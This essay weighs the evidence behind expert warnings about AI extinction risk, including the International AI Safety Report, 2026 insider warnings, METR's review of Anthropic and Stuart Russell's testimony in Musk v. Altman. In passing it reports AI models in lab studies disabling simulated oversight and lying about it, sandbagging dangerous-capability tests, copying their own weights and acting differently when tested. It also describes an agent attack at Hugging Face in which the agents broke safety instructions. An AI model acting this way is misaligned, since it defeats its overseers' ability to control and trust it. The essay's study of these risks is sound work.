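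The list is weaker evidence about the danger than the earlier one. It had passed 50,000 names by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also mentions Steve Bannon. The number of signatures shows that the policy has support, which matters in a democracy, but most signatories have no more technical knowledge than the people they hope to persuade.

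### The report that governments commissioned

Experts can also speak together by writing down what they know and letting others criticize it. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned such a scientific report, and its first edition appeared in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio chaired.

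A team of over 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. An advisory panel then commented on a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations. Bengio and colleagues state that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. China is among the 29, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say over the content. They made no policy recommendations.

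The contributors disagree about a great deal and seem unlikely to settle on a single p(doom). The senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Narayanan, who had opposed the 2023 statement, and Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Meta was among the companies that reviewed the draft.

The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual, including the chair, so being listed as a contributor commits a person to even less than signing a petition does. The report's authority comes from how the team produced it, since the writers had to cite evidence for their claims and people inclined to object could do so before publication.

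### What they could agree on about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be capable of undermining control, tend to use that ability, and be in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

The evidence on capability comes mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about their actions. Other models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. But models of that time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent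 computing power, and they lost track of long tasks.

A simple experiment shows how a harmful tendency could arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, and during training both goals led to the same behavior. A more capable system could go wrong in the same way with a more important goal.

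Opportunity depends on what people let a system do. An AI agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself, while a customer service chatbot without that access could not.

In the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, and that the evidence could not show whether today's behavior would lead to such a risk. They noted that some experts consider extinction plausible and others do not. They attributed the wider disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They cited Grace's and Field's surveys as evidence that experts disagree, but did not adopt the surveys' 5% median as an estimate of the risk.

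These findings are weaker than the 2023 statement because they don't include the claim that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but they are much better supported. Another specialist can look up the coin experiment and repeat it, which isn't possible with a signature. The statement is evidence that qualified people are worried, and the report shows how much of that worry they can defend to colleagues who don't share it. They can defend, for example, the finding that making AI systems reliably do what people intend remains an unsolved scientific problem, which bears directly on the burden of proof.

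In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which soon reached a similar view of control methods. Its first report found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking." This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and at least three other members helped with the International AI Safety Report.

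In September 2026 the panel assessed the Hugging Face attack. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio says that the three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory." For the panel, the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which is close to LeCun's explanation. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

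The attack contradicts the February finding less directly than it might appear to. The UN panel defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, whereas Bengio and colleagues had required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents did not escape permanently. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

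### Comparison with the climate panel

The usual model for this kind of report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for the world's governments since 1988. It draws on a mature field. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and dozens of research groups now run the same scenarios through their climate models and compare the results. Scientists can often trace differences in the results to a particular process, such as how clouds respond to warming.

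The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. In 2021, for example, the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. Readers can tell both how large the effect is and how sure the scientists are.

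The International AI Safety Report has broad review, regular editions and an open record of disagreement. It could use scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. It had no shared model for loss of control, and it lists detailed threat modeling and uncertainty estimates among the missing evidence on that risk. The chapter on loss of control also has no defined scale of likelihood, and it describes the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous."

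Borrowing the IPCC's vocabulary would not fix this, and leaving out the probability was the more honest choice. If the writers had called loss of control "unlikely," which in the IPCC's terms means a probability of 33% or less, readers would have assumed that theory and measurement supported the word. Experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than half, and governments would learn nothing from a term wide enough to cover them all.

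Governments also play a larger part in the IPCC. They approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but also lets them soften the wording. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how any such body must reconcile governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Bengio and colleagues had that freedom, but governments can more easily ignore a report they never approved.

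AI also changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete each full assessment, and its main conclusions about physics hold up well between assessments. The International AI Safety Report covers only evidence from before December 2025. Within eight months of that date, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a chapter based mostly on laboratory experiments was out of date.

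## Warnings from inside the laboratories in 2026

People who work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use new models months before release and see test results and incidents that outsiders may never hear about. In 2026 many of them said publicly that they were worried.

### A resignation and the replies to it

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that senior figures tone this down for the press. Vennavally-Rao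 (2026) reported in *Why the latest AI warning is hitting differently* that the announcement had nearly 160 million views within two days.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied to Coxon's post within two hours, saying that Coxon was right. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, the figure Hinton then called not unreasonable. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ..."

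Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from other laboratory staff. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among colleagues and said there was no viable scientific plan for dealing with AI that repeatedly improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid every bad outcome. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

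Anthropic had been describing a similar danger for months. In June it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, and it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company said it had not reached that point and might never do so, but that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

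Some commentators criticized the warnings. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers that they need not worry about extinction within five years, and that constant talk of it was making the real harms of AI worse. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told Vennavally-Rao that the 10% figure felt like "a number thrown out for effect," but he took Coxon's concerns seriously because they came from someone who worked with the technology every day. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do.

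### What laboratory staff are in a position to know

These researchers are the closest counterparts in AI to the Thiokol engineers. Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger studies whether people can control them, so he resembles an engineer who works on the seal that might fail.

The largest difference from Thiokol is that the machine they fear does not exist yet. Coxon told CNN that today's models did not scare him, but that he feared people would use AI to make AI more intelligent. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July to be low, and METR agreed after seeing private data (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

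Inside knowledge helps predict a future AI system only to the extent that the system will resemble present ones. A researcher who has used an unreleased model has an advantage in predicting what companies will sell next spring, but that advantage shrinks for systems several generations later, especially if other AI systems design them.

Even knowledge of present models has a weakness that Thiokol's knowledge of its O-rings did not. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says that models recognize when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." If a model, unlike an O-ring, can behave better when it is being tested, then the test results to which insiders have special access may be a poorer guide to how it will act in use.

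The insiders' main statements fall into the five kinds of claim as follows:

| Kind of claim | What insiders said | How much inside access helps |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems | Models know when someone is testing them | A great deal |
| Control methods | Nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence | A great deal |
| Future capabilities | AI will soon improve itself and become superhuman | Somewhat, because insiders see progress early |
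| Probability of catastrophe | More than 10% within a decade | Little |
| Policy | Governments should prepare ways to slow development | Little on whether to slow down, more on how |

Hubinger's statement about control is the strongest of these as expert testimony. An outsider who reads all the published research and finds no method for controlling superintelligence cannot rule out that a company has an unpublished one. Hubinger would almost certainly know if Anthropic had one. His job qualifies him to say that the plan is missing, though Zeteo's editors asked sarcastically whether producing it wasn't his job. Wang's post adds some support from a colleague who has worked at two laboratories.

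Hubinger, however, gave no calculation for the 10% figure in his post, and Wolfe, who also works at a leading laboratory, would not offer a number. A model's test results don't show how governments would respond to a dangerous system or whether people could stop it.

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues believe, so it belongs to none of the five kinds. It is ordinary eyewitness testimony, which requires no expertise in AI. Marcus, who rejects the prediction of extinction, accepts that Coxon's three years at the two companies put him in a position to describe what many people there think. The replies from current staff support him, although those who agreed had more reason to reply than those who didn't. The replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly common, but they don't show whether it is justified.

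When Coxon accused both companies of not acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself, because he expected pressure to make companies "cut corners" later. That is mainly a judgment about policy, and people who never worked at these companies can also assess it. News reports called him a whistleblower, which suggests someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, called him to testify at an October hearing as lawmakers considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

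### More than a thousand signatures

Daley said he would have been more alarmed if a plurality of employees had spoken out, and there is a good statistical reason for this. Suppose that 5,000 people work on frontier models, that there is no real danger, and that each person still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning with a dramatic warning in a given year. The chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. One such resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger, however many people read about it.

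A letter published six weeks earlier better indicates how widespread the concern is. Employees of frontier AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

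The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted by SmarterX. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as having the tools ready in case slowing down ever becomes necessary. The request includes no probability of extinction, and a person could sign it because they feared extinction or because they thought rapid automation would make cyberattacks hard to control.

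Signers also risked little, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI might one day speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace it (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter shows broad support for a mild request, and Coxon's resignation was a severe warning from one person, so neither shows that a thousand insiders share Hubinger's estimate.

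The signatories do know firsthand how competition affects their employers, which matters for policy. A company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. Coxon said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. When people on several sides of a race ask for an outside authority to help control its speed, their request is useful testimony that they doubt they can control it themselves.

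### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Many people read Hubinger's post as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Serazio (2026) makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that insiders who talk about extinction are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, while the damage AI already does gets less attention. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the offering (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

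A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate what its models will soon be able to do. It has much less reason to announce that it has no plan for controlling them, because that invites regulation and lawsuits. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that Hubinger's admission concerned superintelligence, which Anthropic does not sell yet. Still, a listener who suspects marketing should discount the claims about capabilities more than the admission about control.

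In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the theory that AI companies' warnings are a way to promote themselves. He writes that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also writes that the heads of the laboratories gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed.

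This is a strong reply to the charge of marketing, but it also weakens the idea that insiders are frightened by something they have seen. Warnings that Amodei and others gave before they had companies cannot have been based on those companies' secret test results. If academics without access give roughly the same probabilities as insiders, access may not explain the insiders' estimates. The comparison is rough, because Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the survey question Alexander quotes has no deadline.

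A change of mind would be better evidence than a long-held fear, because a general tendency to worry cannot explain why someone has become more worried. Christiano has worried about AI for at least a decade, but Chivers reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

### What a costly warning proves

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if investors take his warnings as a sign of AI's power, and lose money if governments respond with strict regulation. He also faced personal attacks. Marcus, who is not an ally of his, describes false stories about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an online thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

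Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity's survival. Zeteo's editors asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the stock offering had made them rich. The question is fair, because people can say they would give up money without giving up any.

The earlier example, in which a scientist warned with a probability of 50% if the danger was real and 10% if it wasn't, shows how much a real sacrifice should matter. Suppose those figures describe what an insider sincerely believes, and that a fifth of the insiders who are not worried would warn anyway because it helps their company. The probability of a warning is then

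0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the danger is real

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 if it is not

The ratio falls from 5 to about 2.1, and a listener who starts at 1% ends at about 2% instead of 5%. If warning requires such a large sacrifice that nobody does it insincerely, the ratio returns to 5. This is true even if the sacrifice also deters half of the sincere people, because that halves both probabilities.

Sincere people can be wrong, so in this example a sacrifice could raise the ratio above 5 only if the people most willing to make one were also the best judges. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to skill. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he can estimate the probability of extinction well.

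Selection is a bigger problem than dishonesty for warnings from people in safety jobs. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to apply for work on controlling it. Suppose that 80% of a safety team would warn of extinction whatever they found at work, and that the other 20% would respond to the evidence as in the original example. The probability that a team member warns is then 90% if the danger is real and 82% if it is not. The ratio is only 1.1, so a listener who put the probability of the danger at 1% would raise it to 1.1% after hearing the warning.

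Such people may still be right, and a listener can examine the reasons they had for their fear before they took the job. But the listener should not treat their job at Anthropic as further evidence that the fear is justified. The discount applies much less to a specific finding, such as that a control method failed in a test, because colleagues can check it however worried its author was.

Selection affects Coxon less than Hubinger, because pretraining attracts people who want to make models more capable. Hubinger knows more about control, but his alarm is less surprising given his job. Selection also works in the other direction, since some of the people most afraid of AI refuse to work at a frontier laboratory and a survey of the staff would miss them.

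### What METR confirmed, and what Anthropic removed

Outsiders can sometimes check insiders' claims directly. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI in research. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

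METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

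This supports one of the insiders' important claims, that AI is already accelerating the development of AI, which many outsiders had doubted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial effect, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Insiders, Mowshowitz writes, "were already shouting from the rooftops." People with access judged this question better than people without it, which is the kind of track record Goldman recommends looking for.

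Insiders' impressions are still no substitute for measurement. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This was partly because of the survey's sample and wording, but METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. If people find it hard to judge how AI affects their own daily work, their estimates of its effect on humanity call for at least as much caution.

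METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

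A company using fear to sell shares would have rounded that number up. Anthropic had an incentive to understate it, because its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the November assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." People who check company warnings only for exaggeration will miss cases in which a company gains by understating.

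The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by reporting that METR shared its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers."

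That reason is sensible if rapid progress is dangerous, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same one. Readers have to take METR's word for much of its argument. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR had no shares to sell and had expected a different answer. But other specialists cannot check the redacted material for flaws, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

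METR's figure of 2 describes the speed of progress on well-specified tasks. It makes a short timetable for superintelligence more credible, but it does not show whether Anthropic lacks a plan for alignment, as Hubinger stated, or how likely extinction is.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checks of this kind depend on employees willing to talk. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

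OpenAI called it a "breach of trust." The company said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers who wrote the letter also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open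 disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Both accounts could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality policy and still frighten the people who work under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint in 2024, describing a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

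The dispute matters to anyone who is reassured when insiders say nothing. Fear of being fired makes their silence weaker evidence of safety, as embarrassment may have done before the 2023 extinction statement. If that fear silences four out of five people who would otherwise warn, one scientist's silence lowers a listener's estimate of the danger only from 1% to about 0.9%. METR has a similar problem, because employees who think they could be fired for talking to its staff will probably tell them less.

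## An AI scientist in court: Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman

In 2026 a federal judge in Oakland, California, had to decide which of Stuart Russell's warnings about AI a jury could hear as expert testimony. Russell is an AI scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk's lawyers had hired him as a witness against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and provided most of its early money. He accused the defendants of betraying its charitable purpose by turning it into a business.

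Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Russell tell the jury that AI carries substantial risks and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, but not that it might cause a catastrophe. Some of her reasons apply to anyone who hears a p(doom), and others only to a trial about a charity.

### What the law asks of an expert

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, which jurors can seldom check, so American judges screen those opinions first. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Trial Magazine (2025) reprints, covers witnesses with expert "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education." The side that calls such a witness must show that each of these is more likely than not:

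- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony has sufficient facts or data behind it;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony meets the rule's conditions, a requirement that was previously implied. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* explains that many judges had misapplied the earlier version by admitting weakly supported opinions and leaving jurors to evaluate them. The amendment also reworded the last condition, partly to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. Daniel Capra, who worked on the amendment, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence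 702* that a presidential science adviser had asked the rules committee for standards to keep forensic testimony from being "overstated."

Judges decide whether a method is reliable with guidance from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges can weigh these factors differently depending on the subject.

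*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this screening to engineers and others who rely on experience, and it shows why credentials are not enough. A worn tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, a tire engineer, testified for the family that the tire was defective, a conclusion he reached by elimination. Running a tire with too little air or too much weight tends to leave four kinds of marks on it. According to the US Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, Carlson ruled out this kind of abuse unless he found enough evidence of at least two of the four, and if he saw no other abuse, he blamed a defect. This tire showed some signs of all four, but he judged them too slight to count.

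In *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael*, the trial judge accepted Carlson's qualifications but excluded his opinion. The tire was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. The US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. The justices asked whether Carlson could reliably tell why this particular tire had failed, which he could not establish just by showing that his method worked in general. An AI scientist who gives a p(doom) can face the same difficulty.

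Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even a relevant and reliable opinion if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something the jury has to decide. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it might lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as fear. Jurors who believed that OpenAI might kill their children could find against it even if it had broken no promise to Musk.

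### Russell's four opinions

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell altogether. At a hearing on March 13, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters, its lawyers did not dispute his academic credentials but argued that his opinions had too little scientific support and were merely his personal views. She ruled on March 25, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

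| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the dispute | Admitted |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the dispute | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | Based only on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
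| If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic | Speculative, and dependent on other people's probabilities | Excluded |

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. He had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including its safety. She therefore did not exclude his fourth opinion for lack of expertise. Similarly, the trial judge in *Kumho Tire* had not doubted that Carlson was an engineer.

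OpenAI also objected that Russell had not examined its safety practices. Unlike the Thiokol engineers, who knew their O-rings, he lacked knowledge of the specific system at issue. The judge answered that his general opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. If AI is dangerous and commercial pressure makes it more so, a promise to develop it as a charity matters more.

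The judge's ruling on incentives was her most generous. Economists study incentives, and a computer scientist is not an obvious authority on them. She pointed to Russell's experience in the field, his work on AI safety policy, and the evidence he cited of massive private investment. She also relied on a 2010 appeals decision that let a witness testify based on forty years in an industry. That decision predates the 2023 amendment, and a stricter judge might have asked how Russell's experience enabled him to assess the strength of the incentives.

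### Probabilities that were not his own

At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years and had no scientific basis for doing so. Compounded over the decade, that would be about 10 to 26 percent. The lawyer added that such testimony might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had not quantified the risk but had cited industry leaders' estimates to support his view that it existed.

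Gonzalez Rogers excluded the fourth opinion because of this reply. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, so she held that he would merely be passing on hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that what it asserts is true. Courts distrust it because nobody can question the person who made it. If a witness reports that a company's chief executive puts the risk at 20%, the other side cannot ask the executive how he arrived at that figure, what outcome he had in mind or whether he was repeating someone else's estimate.

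Rule 703 lets experts base an opinion on hearsay and other inadmissible material if experts in their field would reasonably rely on it. A doctor, for example, can diagnose a patient from a colleague's notes. But the expert has to use the material to form an opinion, and Russell had not used the probabilities to form one of his own. OpenAI's lawyers complained that he "hasn't analyzed" them.

A listener outside court has good reason to share this objection. Russell's decades of experience add nothing to an executive's estimate when he repeats it, although an audience may well assume they do. Citing a survey of AI researchers instead would have given the numbers a clear source, but the respondents had not explained their answers either.

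Gonzalez Rogers's other ground was Rule 403. To the extent that the fourth opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities," she wrote, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. Jurors have little way to evaluate a probability given without reasoning, but it may still frighten them.

Gonzalez Rogers also excluded one insider's warning as hearsay. Musk wanted to use social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Musk argued that he needed the posts only to show that he had sued in time, but she rejected that argument as irrelevant. She did allow testimony about an article on AI regulation that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, had written for The Economist, because lawyers had been able to question them about it under oath. Jacob Coxon's resignation post would probably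 face the same hearsay objection as the executive's posts unless Coxon came to court himself.

### "It is a real risk"

Russell worded his fourth opinion without a probability, saying only that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them. Since Gonzalez Rogers had mainly criticized the borrowed numbers, both sides could claim that her order supported their position.

The lawyers argued the issue on April 30, before the jury entered the courtroom. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI objected and that Molo argued the order barred only numerical estimates. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and ruled that Russell could say nothing about catastrophe or extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that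 she said he could testify to "the risks I've found credible."

Molo called it ironic that a company claiming to care about safety wanted to keep the jury from hearing about the danger. "It is a real risk," he said, and added that everyone could die. "I believe that you believe that," the judge answered. She also found it ironic that Musk was building the same technology through his own company, xAI, and said that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands.

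She then gave a reason unrelated to the quality of Russell's evidence. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but she would not let this one get sidetracked.

The second ruling went further than the first. In March the judge had objected to unexplained probabilities, which Russell could have dropped. In April she barred the subject itself because the jury could decide what Musk had been promised without knowing whether AI could end humanity, so better methods would not have made Russell's testimony on it admissible.

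### What the jurors heard

Russell testified on May 4. According to Local News Matters, he described threats on a "societal scale," including very high unemployment, the rapid spread of disinformation and powerful tools in the hands of "people with evil intent." *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also lists racial and gender discrimination, and emotional attachments to chatbots that draw some users into psychosis.

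He also explained how competition makes these dangers worse. The company that develops AGI first would gain a large and growing lead, so a handful of companies might come to control most of the world's economic activity. Companies therefore feel they have to stay in the race, and safety may become "a secondary consideration." He called making AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem."

That last statement, which Russell made without giving a probability, is the most important thing the jurors heard from him. It concerns control methods, on which he is an expert. The International AI Safety Report had reached much the same conclusion, even though its contributors disagreed about extinction.

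Under cross-examination, Russell agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI, though he said he did not know whether it was. The question was useful because it tested whether Russell would apply his reasoning to the man paying him. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Russell's fee was $5,000 an hour.

Russell probably didn't form his opinions for the fee, because he had been giving public warnings for years before Musk sued. The fact that Musk's lawyers chose him matters more, because each side in a trial looks for experts whose views help its case. Jurors who hear one worried scientist therefore learn little about how many of his colleagues agree, which a survey would show much better.

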